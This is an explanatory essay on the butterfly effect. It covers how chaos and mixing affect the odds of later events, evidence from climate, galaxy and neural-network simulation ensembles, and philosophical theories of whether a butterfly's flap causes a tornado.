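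(Mathematicians call a system *exact* if the distance between any two smoothly spread sets of odds shrinks to zero even for the finest description. *Exactness, K-property and infinite mixing* (2012) gives this criterion, a theorem due to Lin. The doubling map meets it. The baker's map does not, because exactness requires irreversibility, as *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) explains.)

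Gibbs dealt with the problem by dividing the possible states into a finite number of cells and recording only which cell the system was in. Barkan objects that the choice of cells is arbitrary. He shows that mixing gives a similar result for any finite list of quantities that instruments can measure, such as average positions or speeds. Either way, "the act makes no difference to the odds" is true only relative to a level of description. It holds for an event as coarse as a tornado in Texas, but not for the event that the air is in one of the states a flap would have led to, which has probability 1 after the flap and 0 otherwise.

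### A flap against a fixed background

Mixing is defined by comparing broad groups of states, but the butterfly effect is usually about two worlds that differ only by one flap of a butterfly's wings. Park therefore holds everything else fixed, down to the last molecule, and asks whether the flap changes the probability of a tornado much later.

He begins by splitting the state of the world into the butterfly and everything else, whose actual, exact state he calls *k*. The many slightly different ways the butterfly can flap form one region of butterfly states, and the many nearby ways of not flapping form another. (He leaves out remote alternatives, such as the butterfly being in Japan.) Since the world is deterministic, each exact butterfly state combined with *k* either leads to a tornado at the later time or does not.

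Park compares the two regions to cookies with sprinkles, where the sprinkles are the butterfly states that lead to a tornado. Chaos makes the sprinkles tiny, numerous and evenly scattered over both cookies, so they cover almost the same share of each. It follows that

P(tornado, given a flap and *k*) ≈ P(tornado) ≈ P(tornado, given no flap and *k*).

The odds stay almost unchanged even if some ways of flapping are more probable than others, for example if the butterfly tends to flap hard. The probabilities just can't vary so sharply between similar flaps that they favor the scattered ones that lead to a particular outcome. This argument goes back to Henri Poincaré, and it also explains why a roulette wheel is fair even when croupiers have quite different habits.

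But Park admits in an appendix that the result does not follow from mixing alone. Mixing applies to groups of states with a size above zero. If the background is fixed at a single exact value, only the butterfly's state can vary, and the resulting group has zero size within the full set of states, just as a line has zero area. The ordinary formula for conditional probability then gives zero divided by zero. Park avoids this by defining probabilities over the butterfly's states alone.

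Some regions this thin, however, don't spread out at all. In the baker's map, a vertical line of starting points gets shorter with every round, because the map stretches only sideways. If a flap changed the world only in such a shrinking direction, its effects would soon disappear. Park replies that if the flap can alter the tornado, its effects must include some stretching direction, and that the equations of the weather are so interlinked that the differences should spread everywhere. He supports this with a simulation of Lorenz's 1963 three-variable model of convection, in which a line of starting states spreads over the whole region where the model's trajectories settle. This is a good reason to expect the result for the weather, but it isn't a proof. In the 2023 draft, he wrote only that he strongly suspected it.

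The argument also depends on some uncertainty about the flap itself. If we fix the exact flap as well as *k*, the probability of the tornado is either 0 or 1, and changing the flap may switch it from one to the other. A few micrometres' uncertainty in the wing's path could produce all the uncertainty about a storm, just as a starting interval a billionth wide fills the whole range after 30 steps of the doubling map.

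### Two routes to unchanged odds

Often, an act leaves the odds of an event unchanged because it has nothing to do with the event. Park imagines that John sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. No variation in the sneeze could stop the tornado in the time remaining, so the tornado's probability is the same with or without the sneeze. Park calls this *insensitivity*.

The sneeze leaves the odds unchanged because every version of it leads to the tornado. A flap long before the tornado leaves them unchanged for the opposite reason, *hypersensitivity*. Countless small variations in the flap would prevent the tornado and countless others would allow it, but they are so finely mixed that flapping and not flapping lead to tornadoes equally often.

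We cannot tell the two routes apart from unchanged odds alone, just as experiments with the switch could not show whether it controlled the lamp. A single act can also move from one route to the other over time. For the first 28 steps in the table, the later half is insensitive to the choice of interval. For the next step, it depends on the choice completely and predictably. After that, if the act has also disturbed the later digits, the later half is hypersensitive to the act.

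Park describes a change in the distant past as re-rolling the dice for the present. Suppose a particular Texas county has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tornado on a given afternoon, and one strikes. Had a butterfly behaved differently long before, the county would have had a fresh 1 in 10,000 chance, so it would almost certainly have escaped. Sunshine in the Mojave Desert that afternoon would probably have survived the re-roll, because it was probable to begin with. (Park thinks there is no definite answer to whether any of this makes the butterfly a cause of the tornado.)

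He insists on the exact background because, if we described it only roughly, "re-rolling" would affect even the weather on a distant planet that no influence from the butterfly could have reached in time. We would then have to say that a tornado there would probably not have happened without the flap. Holding the background fixed removes this spurious dependence.

### An electron at the edge of the universe

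A very small disturbance can change what happens. In 1978, the physicist Michael Berry published a calculation of how the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would affect oxygen molecules colliding in a closed container. In Park's account of the calculation, the electron has noticeably changed where the molecules collide by the 56th collision.

Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats the calculation with a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy. He treats air molecules as hard balls about 10⁻¹⁰ metres in radius that travel about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions. If a ball's direction is slightly off, it hits the next ball in slightly the wrong place, and its direction after the rebound is off by about a thousand times as much, which is the distance between collisions divided by the radius.

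The Andromedan butterfly is 10²² metres away, and its wing weighs a hundredth of a gram and moves one centimetre. By Palmer's estimate, the wing's changing gravitational pull alters the angle of a molecule's first collision on Earth by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Thirty collisions multiply this change by 10⁹⁰, and the molecule may then be travelling in any direction. Collisions are about a nanosecond apart, so this takes about 30 nanoseconds once the pull has arrived. For the electron at the edge of the universe, Palmer estimates about 50 collisions, and a course note by the physicist Hammett gives about 60. The estimates are close because each collision multiplies the disturbance by about a thousand, so an error of a factor of a billion in its initial size changes the answer by only three collisions.

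Givental (2026) gets a similar result in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* for a ball on a frictionless billiard table. The table is four metres square, with a round obstacle one metre in radius at its centre. Enlarging the obstacle by 10⁻³⁵ metres, far less than any instrument could detect, sends the ball on a visibly different path by its 30th bounce off the obstacle. A ball moving at 20 metres per second makes those 30 bounces in nine seconds.

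The Andromedan butterfly still has no appreciable influence over the odds. Givental puts the quantum uncertainty in a particle's position at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a ten-millionth of the size of a molecule. If the first collision's angle is uncertain by a similar fraction, about 10⁻⁷ radians, a shift of 10⁻⁹⁰ gives a total variation distance of roughly 10⁻⁸³ for one molecule. The atmosphere has about 10⁴⁴ molecules. If their uncertainties are independent, the total variation distance for all of them together is at most 10⁻³⁹, and later collisions cannot increase the first push's effect on the odds. The pull changes the path of every molecule in the air within a microsecond but leaves the air's temperature and pressure as they were.

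Meteorologists disagree about the next step, whether rearranged molecules go on to change the pattern of storms. Palmer allows a couple of weeks for this to happen.

Givental goes further, arguing that exact trajectories are an idealisation and that the universe has no single predetermined future. He starts from the view, common among physicists, that lengths below about 10⁻³⁵ metres have no meaning. If he is right, Park has no exact background to hold fixed, and there may be no fact about which storms would have followed without the flap. There would still be odds, because they don't depend on the world having an exact state.

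### Which systems mix?

Park assumes that the weather mixes, at least approximately, but nobody has proved it. Mixing is hard to prove even for very simple systems. *The Lorenz attractor is mixing* proves it for Lorenz's three-variable convection model, and according to *Superpolynomial and polynomial mixing for semiflows and flows* (2017), that model mixes exponentially fast. The same paper describes other chaotic flows for which nobody could yet prove mixing at a comparable speed. Even with a proof that a system mixes, we can't tell whether an act's influence on the odds will fade in a month or in a billion years unless we know how fast the system mixes.

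Some chaotic systems do not mix completely. The *standard map* describes a rotor that is kicked at regular intervals. Mathematicians had long been unable to prove, for even one strength of kick, that the map was chaotic over more than a negligible share of its states. *Positivity of metric entropy of the standard map at large parameters* (2026) shows that for very strong kicks it is, to leading order, as chaotic as a random model. But for many strengths, however large, the map also has "islands" of regular motion, and a trajectory that starts on an island stays there. *Quantitative exponential mixing for the randomized Chirikov standard map* (2026) therefore concludes that we cannot expect the whole map to mix, and studies a version with added randomness instead. An act that moved the rotor off an island into the surrounding chaos could change its odds permanently.

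Such combinations are common. Korsch and Zimmer's *Chaotic Billiards* describes an intricate mixture of regular and irregular motion as the typical case for a ball on a frictionless table. Even complete mixing usually occurs only among states with the same total energy. An act that added energy to an otherwise sealed system would therefore change the long-run odds, however thoroughly the system mixed afterwards.

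Unlike a sealed system, the real atmosphere is driven by sunlight and slowed by friction, so its trajectories settle into a limited range of states, called an *attractor*, that shifts with the seasons. Park argues that the same reasoning still applies. Two sets of starting states, one with the flap and one without, should spread over the same attractor as it changes and give the same chance of a tornado on a given date. Hammett points out that butterflies cannot make it snow in New York in July, but they might make it rain six times that month instead of seven, or on the 28th instead of the 30th.

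The attractor also depends on the composition of the air. An act that changes it, such as releasing large amounts of carbon dioxide, changes the range of weather over which every starting state eventually spreads. Mixing does not erase that effect on the odds as long as the air stays changed.

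## What do repeated computer simulations show?

Climate scientists can run a model of the atmosphere many times, and two runs that start almost alike are enough to show trajectory divergence. Measuring an act's distributional impact takes more work because it requires one group of runs with the act and another without it. Most experiments have only one group, in which researchers give each run its own tiny disturbance. They use the group to estimate the odds that all its runs share.

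### Thirty histories of one climate

Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, used the same model to simulate the climate from 1920 to 2100 thirty times. Twenty-eight of the runs started from the same state as the first, except for random differences of about 10⁻¹⁴°C in air temperature, the size of the computer's rounding errors. The remaining run started with ocean temperatures that were off by one day. All thirty had the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, which followed the historical record up to 2005 and a high-emissions scenario after that.

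Within weeks, the simulated atmosphere retained no trace of its starting state. By 2100 the world had warmed by about 5°C in every run, and the runs differed by only 0.4°C. Regional histories differed far more. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the East Coast of the United States warmed by about 3°C in one run and cooled by about 3°C in another. That gap is about 600 trillion times the size of the original disturbance. Between 2013 and 2046, winters in part of Asia cool by 3°C in one run and warm by 6°C in another.

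The greenhouse gases, unlike the nudges, clearly changed the odds. Kay and colleagues also ran the model for 1,500 years with conditions fixed as they were in 1850. In most regions, 34-year winter temperature trends varied about as much in this fixed climate as in the warming one. So the gases moved the whole distribution towards warmth but hardly changed its width, while the nudges determined where in the distribution each run fell.

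Even a large change in the odds may not show up in a single history. Kay and colleagues found statistically significant increases in heat waves nearly everywhere between the 2010s and the 2040s when they used all thirty runs, but far fewer regions showed a significant change in one run picked at random.

The project later grew to 40 runs, as UCAR's *40 Earths* describes. All of them started with nearly the same ocean, and the deep ocean can keep traces of its starting state for thousands of years. The successor project uses several starting ocean states. According to the Climate Data Gateway, eighty of its runs come from four ocean states, twenty from each, with the usual 10⁻¹⁴-degree changes to the air temperature. Researchers can compare these groups of twenty to see whether the state of the ocean changes the odds. Runs 51 to 100 use smoothed figures for the smoke from fires between 1990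 and 2020, so researchers can also compare two large groups that differ in something people might influence.

### Could a real flap do the same?

A climate-model nudge is much bigger than a butterfly's. The CESM model divides the Earth into squares about one degree wide, or roughly 110 kilometres at the equator. Warming the whole column of air above one square by 10⁻¹⁴°C takes about a thousand joules, far more than a butterfly uses in a flap. A flap also disturbs only a few cubic centimetres of air at first, where friction quickly slows small motions. The ensembles do not show whether the disturbance could grow, which meteorologists argued about in *Physics Today* in 2024.

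Palmer began the exchange by arguing that weather forecasts seem to have a fixed time limit, however small the initial uncertainty. Ordinary chaos doesn't imply such a limit. In the doubling map, each extra digit of precision adds the same amount of time to the forecast, so a good enough measurement could extend it as far as one liked. In Palmer's picture, smaller errors grow faster, so each extra digit adds less time than the last. Suppose an error takes four days to spread to the largest eddies from eddies half their size, two days for the step before that, one day for the one before that, and so on. Even an infinitely small error would then reach the largest eddies in eight days.

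Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replied that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because its flap is so small that friction between molecules turns the motion into heat before it can grow. They accept sensitive dependence on starting conditions but treat it as a separate claim. In an interview for *National Geographic*, Pielke told Campbell that the answer was "a categorical NO".

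In his answer, printed under *Butterfly effects*, Palmer calls their model plausible but heuristic, and points out that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the effect. He cites recent work on turbulence suggesting that large-scale winds may be sensitive even to the motions of single molecules. If so, a flap could still affect the weather after friction has turned its motion into heat, because it has still rearranged the molecules.

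The dispute is about whether a butterfly's flap eventually changes the course of the weather, and the odds of a tornado may be much the same either way. If friction damps out the flap's effect, the same storms happen with or without it. If the effect grows, the argument from mixing suggests that it would prevent about as many tornadoes as it causes.

Machine-learning weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of fluid motion, may be a poor way to find out how much a small disturbance changes later weather. Selz and Craig tested how such models respond to tiny disturbances. PreventionWeb's *AI meets its match* reports that initial differences grew much more slowly in the models than in reality, where storm clouds and rain amplify them quickly. A model can forecast tomorrow's weather well and still badly underestimate how much a nudge would change next week's.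 If forecasters built an ensemble from tiny nudges alone, its runs would stay too close together, and the forecast would understate the uncertainty.

### Galaxies with a twin

Genel, Bryan and colleagues (2018), in *A Quantification of the Butterfly Effect in Cosmological Simulations*, did something similar with a simulated universe. They stopped it when it was a little over a billion years old, made copies, and moved every particle in each copy by a random distance of up to about 10⁻⁷ parsecs. That is roughly eight times the distance to the Moon, which is tiny compared with a galaxy. They then ran the copies forward by billions of years, in most cases to the present day.

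Each set had only two to four runs, but a run could contain thousands of galaxies, and the researchers could match about 98% of them with their twins in another run. In the most detailed version of the full model, twins typically differed by about 12% in the mass of their stars and 25% in radius, but by only 1.5% in the total mass of dark matter around them. One galaxy still had a bright disc that was forming new stars, while in its twin the central black hole had thrown out gas and star formation had largely stopped.

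The statistics of the whole population did not change. The differences between twins followed a bell curve centred on zero, so the galaxies in one copy were not systematically heavier or faster-spinning than those in another. But with so few runs, Genel and colleagues could not measure the odds for any particular galaxy, and a nudge that favoured some galaxies at the expense of others could have left the population's statistics unchanged.

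The researchers also checked whether the divergence was real or a fault of the software. When they repeated a run with no nudge, every digit of the result was the same. The model uses random numbers to decide where stars form, and a tiny shift soon changes which number each cloud of gas receives. When the researchers removed the random numbers, the twins diverged more slowly at first but in nearly all cases still ended up about as far apart.

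In a simplified version without the energy that stars and black holes release back into the gas, differences between twins mostly shrank as the simulation became more detailed, which suggests that much of the divergence in that version was artificial. When the simulation included that energy, the differences mostly settled at a level that more detail did not reduce. Genel and colleagues conclude that the butterfly effect accounts for a significant part of the variation between galaxies in some standard relationships, such as the one between a galaxy's mass and how fast it forms stars.

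### One weight in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them step by step, using examples in a random order. If researchers fix all these random choices, they can repeat the training exactly or with a single change.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training a network to recognise images, then training it again after altering one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The first network classified 90.0% of the test images correctly and the second 90.12%.

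Neural networks with similar test scores can still give different answers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that multiplied one random weight by 1.001 early in training. The resulting networks disagreed with otherwise identical, unaltered networks on an average of 5.14% of test predictions. Networks trained with different random choices disagreed on 5.19%, so changing one weight by a thousandth altered almost as many predictions as changing all the random choices.

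The timing of the change matters a great deal. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed one copy, and then trained both on the same examples in the same order. To compare the finished networks, they blended the two sets of weights in various proportions. If both copies have reached essentially the same solution, the blends work about as well as the originals, so blends that work badly show that the copies have found different solutions.

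In the main experiments, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably led to a different solution. Changes of the same size had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, made any difference by this test. Reordering the neurons did not remove the difference between the two solutions, which suggests that the networks had really learned different things.

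The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so this is not quite chaos in Lorenz's sense. Unlike in the weather, the sensitivity also soon fades. An early nudge redirects the rest of the run, while a late one of the same size does almost nothing. However, Kwok and colleagues found that some language models became more sensitive to nudges during later specialised training if their general training had gone on longer.

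All this makes it hard to tell what a particular training example contributed. If a developer removes one example and retrains, the new network will behave differently, but it might have done so even if the example had been kept. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define an example's influence as the change it makes to the distribution of results over many training runs. They can measure this change by comparing the average or spread of results with and without the example, or by calculating the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

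The choice of measure affects which examples look important. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. The method also identified images of handwritten digits whose removal would change the spread a lot and the average very little, and retraining confirmed this. Removing such an image has a distributional impact that comparing averages would miss and that comparing two single runs could not separate from luck.

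### When the runs end in different climates

In the experiments above, coarse-graining hides most of the divergence. Global warming agrees to within 0.4°C, the population of galaxies looks the same, and the network still gets about 90% of its answers right. Coarse-graining works less well in some cases, such as the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat northwards and help keep northern Europe mild. In some climate models, this circulation has both a strong state and a weak one, and either can sustain itself for a very long time.

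*AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* (Romanou, Rind and colleagues, 2022) reports ten runs of a NASA climate model under identical, intermediate emissions. After 400 years, the Atlantic circulation was strong in eight runs and had collapsed in two. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 16 ended in different states. Yet every run had the same odds of ending with a strong circulation, roughly 80% based on these results.

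Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, found a similar split in a simpler model. They did ten runs for each of three emissions scenarios, starting from different moments of a long simulation. The circulation survived the full thousand years in every run under low emissions and collapsed in every run under high emissions. Under intermediate emissions it survived in some runs and collapsed in others, and the global average temperature could differ by up to 1°C as a result. The emissions therefore had a very large distributional impact. At the intermediate level, the outcome depended on differences between starting states that were small, though much larger than rounding errors.

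A smaller disturbance can still have a very large effect. *Noise-shaped hysteresis cycles of the AMOC under increasing CO2 forcing* (Cini, Zappa and colleagues, 2025) describes three 6,000-year runs of the same simple model. Carbon dioxide rose very slowly for the first half of each run and fell at the same rate for the second. Two of the runs differed at the start only by a little random noise in air pressure, and the third started from a state eight years earlier. The circulation collapsed and later recovered in all three runs, but the dates of collapse differed by up to about 750 years and the dates of recovery by about 1,500.

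A split like this may not last forever. Börner and colleagues followed eleven runs from similar starting states with carbon dioxide held at 460 parts per million. In some runs the circulation collapsed after 400 to 500 years, and in others it took more than 6,000. Two had not collapsed after 7,000 years, though the researchers expect they eventually would. After a thousand years, then, the runs had two very different climates, but given enough time all of them would probably have the weak circulation. One of the NASA runs went the other way and recovered after centuries in the weak state. Börner and colleagues warn that their model is too simple for reliable predictions about the real Atlantic.

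### How small a shift could anyone detect?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared many training runs that included an example with many that left it out. None of the other experiments makes this comparison for one particular tiny nudge. Suppose someone ran 100 simulations with a butterfly's flap and 100 without it, each with slightly different starting conditions, and the chance of a tornado without the flap was 50%. Even if the flap didn't change the odds, the two groups would rarely contain exactly the same number of tornadoes.

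The share of runs with a tornado has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05, in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. By the usual convention, researchers count a difference as a detection only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 0.14. If the flap raised the chance of a tornado from 50% to 64%, they would miss the effect about half the time. The shift would have to be about 0.20 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

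| Runs in each group | Smallest difference that counts as a detection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 19,000 runs in each group, which for the CESM model would mean more than ten billion hours of processor time. Detecting the shift of 10⁻²⁰ in Shiller's cereal example would take about 2 × 10⁴⁰ runs in each group.

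The threshold is smaller for rare events, but a large proportional change can still fall below it. With 100 runs per group, researchers could easily miss an act that doubled the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. Small ensembles give even less precise estimates. A strong circulation in eight of ten runs is consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the risk of collapse under low emissions were 20%, the circulation would still survive in all ten runs about one time in nine.

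A simulation that shows no change in the odds is weak evidence that the odds stayed the same. Showing that a nudge can change what happens is much easier, since two runs are enough. The main reason to think that tiny nudges barely alter the long-run odds is the theory of mixing, and the simulations are consistent with it.

Pairing each run that includes the flap with one that has the same starting conditions but no flap can help for a while. At first, most pairs will have the same outcome, and their chance variations will cancel. When only 10% of pairs differ, 100 pairs can reveal a shift of about 0.06 instead of 0.14. Once chaos has made the paired runs as different as two unrelated runs, half of the pairs differ and the smallest detectable shift is again 0.14.

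## Did the butterfly cause the tornado?

Suppose the Texas county had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tornado with or without the flap. A tornado strikes, and the county would have escaped if the butterfly had kept still. Someone could accept all of this and still wonder whether the butterfly caused the tornado. The main philosophical theories of causation give conflicting answers, and better meteorology would not reconcile them.

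### Raising the odds

Smoking causes lung cancer, and it makes lung cancer more probable. Patrick Suppes and D. H. Mellor built theories of causation on this idea. In the standard form that Park gives, A causes B only if

P(B, given A and K) > P(B, given not-A and K),

where K describes the background conditions. Without K, too many things would pass the test. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, for example, but once K includes the air pressure, the barometer makes no difference.

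The county's chance of a tornado long after the flap is about the same whether or not the butterfly flapped, so by this test the flap is not a cause. For the same reason, Park rejects Loewer's claim that a flap can change a storm's probability.

Loewer's claim could still be true for a short time, since an act's influence on the odds can peak just before it vanishes, as it did in the doubling map. Park's argument applies only to events late enough for mixing to have removed that influence.

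One could call the butterfly a cause by comparing the exact flap that occurred with not flapping in general, but Park points out that such lopsided comparisons have absurd results. In the butterfly's case, the tornado was certain given the exact flap and the exact background, but had only a 1 in 10,000 chance given just that the butterfly did not flap. Now suppose someone rides a motorcycle to work instead of taking the safer bus, and arrives unhurt. The exact details of the ride made a safe arrival certain, while taking the bus, described only in general terms, would have made it very probable. By the same reasoning, choosing the motorcycle raised the chance of arriving safely.

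### A tornado that would not have happened

David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, started from counterfactual dependence instead. One event depends causally on another if two statements are true:

1. If the first event had happened, the second would have happened.
2. If the first event had not happened, the second would not have happened.

Most philosophers who study such statements count the first as automatically true when both events occurred, so only the second needs testing. Lewis tests it by asking whether the tornado is missing from all the possible worlds that are most like ours except that the butterfly does not flap.

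A butterfly can keep still in countless slightly different ways, and about 1 in 10,000 of these lead to a tornado in the same county. So under a strict reading of Lewis's test, the flap is not a cause. But hardly any everyday claim would pass a test that strict. We say that an ice cube left on the counter would melt, although a tiny share of the possible arrangements of its molecules would make it colder.

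Park therefore considers two looser versions. In one, the second statement is acceptable if the effect would very probably have been absent. Here that probability is 9,999 in 10,000, so the flap is a cause. The other version uses Robert Stalnaker's idea that exactly one world without the flap is closest to ours. That world almost certainly has no tornado in the county, so the flap is almost certainly a cause under this version too.

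This argument works only because the tornado was improbable. The Mojave would probably have been sunny anyway, so the same reasoning does not show that the flap was a cause of the sunshine, even if it disturbed the desert air just as much. The answer also depends on how we describe the effect. Texas is practically certain to have a tornado in any year, so the flap could be a cause of the tornado in this county but not of the fact that Texas had a tornado that year.

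Park also treats the two statements differently. He judges the first by what actually happened and the second by probabilities. If he used probabilities for both, "if the butterfly had flapped, there would have been a tornado" would be false, because its chance would be 1 in 10,000. He replies that a counterfactual is about how the world would differ if something were true, and if it is already true, the world would be no different. Some philosophers, including James Woodward, reject the rule behind this reply. Lee Walters and Robert Williams have shown that the rule follows from several combinations of less disputed rules, so rejecting it would mean giving up some of those too. The disagreement about the butterfly comes largely from the choice of what to compare. The flap looks decisive if we compare the actual tornado with the odds of one without the flap, but irrelevant if we compare the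 odds with and without it.

Lewis later extended his theory to events that happen by pure chance. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), he counts one event as depending on another if, without the second, the first's chance would have been lower by a large factor, such as ten. If someone connects a bomb to a device that sets it off at random, and it explodes, connecting the bomb caused the explosion even if the chance was tiny, because the chance would have been far smaller had nobody connected it. The butterfly's flap fails this test because it leaves the tornado's chance almost the same.

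But Lewis also counts an event as a cause if a chain of such dependent steps connects it to the effect. The first event in a chain may even lower the probability of the last. In his example, someone throws a switch that turns off a reliable machine and turns on an unreliable one for the same job. By luck, the unreliable machine works. Throwing the switch made success less likely, but it caused the steps that led to it.

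A chain of this kind could run from the flap to the tornado. If we describe the air finely enough, Park says, its state at each moment makes its state a moment later highly probable. So even a theory based on probabilities might count the flap as a cause, if it allows chains. Park doubts that this is what people usually mean by a causal chain, because they expect some regularity. If the same large-scale weather returned, the events that followed would almost certainly be different. And the further back we trace the chain, the more finely we have to describe the air, until we are no longer describing anything as large as fronts and clouds.

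### Wiggling the weather

In *Causation As Influence* (2000), which deals only with deterministic laws, Lewis replaced dependence with a looser relation. One event *influences* another if small changes in whether, when or how the first occurs would produce a range of changes in whether, when or how the second occurs. An event is a cause if a chain of influence connects it to the effect. In *Causation, influence, and effluence* (2001), Schaffer illustrates influence with a sniper who shoots a victim while a dog barks in the distance. The victim's fate would have varied in many ways with small changes to the shot, but hardly at all with small changes to the bark.

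Events in chaotic weather are like the sniper's shot. Park concludes that, by Lewis's definition, practically every weather event is causally connected with practically every other that comes long enough afterwards. By that definition, the butterfly caused the tornado, and so did practically every gust and shower in the world that day.

Schaffer argues that Lewis is wrong to analyze causation as influence. Pam sits in a room with one button, and Bob sits in another with a huge switchboard. Both devices are connected to electrodes on Vic. Pam presses her button, Bob merely watches, and Vic gets a shock. By moving his hands slightly, Bob could have changed the shock in hundreds of ways, while Pam could only have pressed earlier, later or not at all. Bob therefore has far more influence over the shock, but Pam caused it. Schaffer thinks Lewis's theory leaves out the physical process that connects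 Pam's hand, but not Bob's, to Vic.

Requiring a physical process between cause and effect would not rule out the butterfly. If its flap grows into a change in the weather, a physical process leads from its wings to the tornado. But such processes also lead from passing lorries and grazing cows to the tornado.

Philosophers have long complained that too many things qualify as causes under Lewis's theories. Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, calls this a major criticism and credits Peter Menzies with naming it "the problem of profligate causation".

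Lewis accepted that an ordinary act can cause many distant events. In the postscripts, he imagines writing a recommendation that gets someone a job. A rival takes a different job, which displaces a third person, who moves elsewhere, marries and has children. Those children and all their descendants will eventually die, and none of them would have existed without the letter. Lewis concludes that he has caused a great many deaths, but he distinguishes this from killing, which he hopes he has never done.

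He suggests the difference is that killing requires a connection that would survive most changes in the circumstances. If someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, only something remarkable could prevent the death. But the chain that begins with the letter would have broken if any of countless details had been different. By this standard, a butterfly could cause a tornado that flattens a house without itself flattening the house.

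### One number in a long sum

Suppose someone simulates the weather twice, once with the butterfly's flap and once without, and gets a tornado only with the flap. Those two runs do not show that flaps tend to produce tornadoes. Over many runs with varied starting conditions, tornadoes would occur about equally often with and without the flap, so a forecaster who saw the butterfly move would have no reason to change the forecast. If causes must correlate with their effects, the first two runs are not enough to show that the flap caused the tornado, and the larger set would be evidence that it didn't.

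*Does butterfly affect?*, a post on an online forum, reaches a similar conclusion by considering noise. It compares the atmosphere to a pot of supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point. A speck of dust can make all the water freeze. In an ordinary room, though, another speck would have done the same a moment later, so it seems wrong to blame the first one. The post proposes taking a chaotic model, adding small random disturbances throughout, and measuring how far one extra flap shifts the whole set of possible outcomes. It predicts that the flap's effect would typically be no larger than the background noise.

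One commenter objected that supercooled water is not chaotic, because any disturbance pushes it towards freezing. If we remove one speck, the others still freeze the water. But if we remove one flap from chaotic weather, the remaining disturbances do not restore the tornado, because they have no tendency to produce it.

The same commenter pointed out that the proposed test answers an interventional question about the odds. Whether this flap caused this tornado is a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense, and answering it does mean removing the flap and holding everything else fixed. The commenter explained chaos with a simpler example. If you add up a long list of whole numbers, changing any one of them from odd to even, or the reverse, changes whether the total is odd or even.

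If the list has 1,000 numbers, switching any one of them from odd to even, or from even to odd, changes the result. But suppose nobody knows the other 999, and each is as likely to be odd as even. Then the total has a 50% chance of being odd whatever we do to the remaining number.

The sum also suggests why it is wrong to blame the butterfly. It may be true that if the 417th number had been one higher, the total would have been odd. The mistake is to treat the 417th number as *the* cause, since raising any of the other 999 by one would have had the same effect. The commenter thought the post should have criticized this arbitrary choice of one cause, rather than the practice of holding everything else fixed. The post's author replied that they agreed on the big picture.

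Another commenter described the noise as a name for small effects that nobody has the knowledge or computing power to calculate. If that is right, the other disturbances have definite values, and we can coherently imagine removing the flap while holding them fixed. If some of the noise is pure chance, what to hold fixed is as unclear as it was with Morgenbesser's coin. Either way, our inability to distinguish the flap's effect from the noise doesn't show that the tornado would have happened without the flap.

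### What the word "cause" is for

For Woodward, the point of causal knowledge is that we can use it to manipulate and control things. This is why people need to tell causes from mere correlations, such as the one between the rooster's crow and the sunrise.

Nobody could control tornadoes with butterflies, because making a butterfly flap gives the same odds of a tornado as keeping it still. One exact flap would bring about the tornado, but only given one exact state of the rest of the atmosphere, which will never recur. Someone who could control a wing that precisely would still need to predict the result. Erik Van Aken similarly argues in *Chaos and cause* that the answer depends on whether we take the perspective of physics or of human agency.

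It doesn't follow that the butterfly is not a cause. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026) argue that our causal concepts rely on features of the world they call infrastructure. One such feature, in Park's summary, is that large-scale behaviour usually does not depend on microscopic details. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward conclude that our concepts and methods are the wrong tools for judging whether causal claims are true where this infrastructure is missing.

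Park goes further and argues that the question has no correct answer. He thinks "cause" combines two ideas, counterfactual dependence and predictable counterfactual dependence. In everyday life the two nearly always go together, because people usually notice a correlation first and then check whether changing one thing changes the other. But physicists found the butterfly effect in the mathematics of chaos, without noticing any correlation between flaps and tornadoes. So ordinary use of the word hasn't settled whether predictability is part of its meaning or only part of how we discover causes.

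He compares this with quantum physics, where measurements on distant entangled particles have also separated ideas that the word "cause" usually combines. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called the everyday concept of cause an "amiably confused jumble" and preferred to leave it that way. Park agrees, and he doubts that philosophers could change such a basic concept by decree. Woodward, by contrast, thinks the concept has a single core, manipulation.

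Disagreement among philosophers' theories is rather weak evidence that the ordinary word "cause" has no definite meaning here, since some of the theories may be wrong. Psychologists have studied more directly how people choose causes. In an article from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Tadeg Quillien discusses why people blame a forest fire on a match rather than on the oxygen in the air. The match is a much better predictor of fire. He warns that this habit can mislead people who want to understand how fire works, because oxygen matters too.

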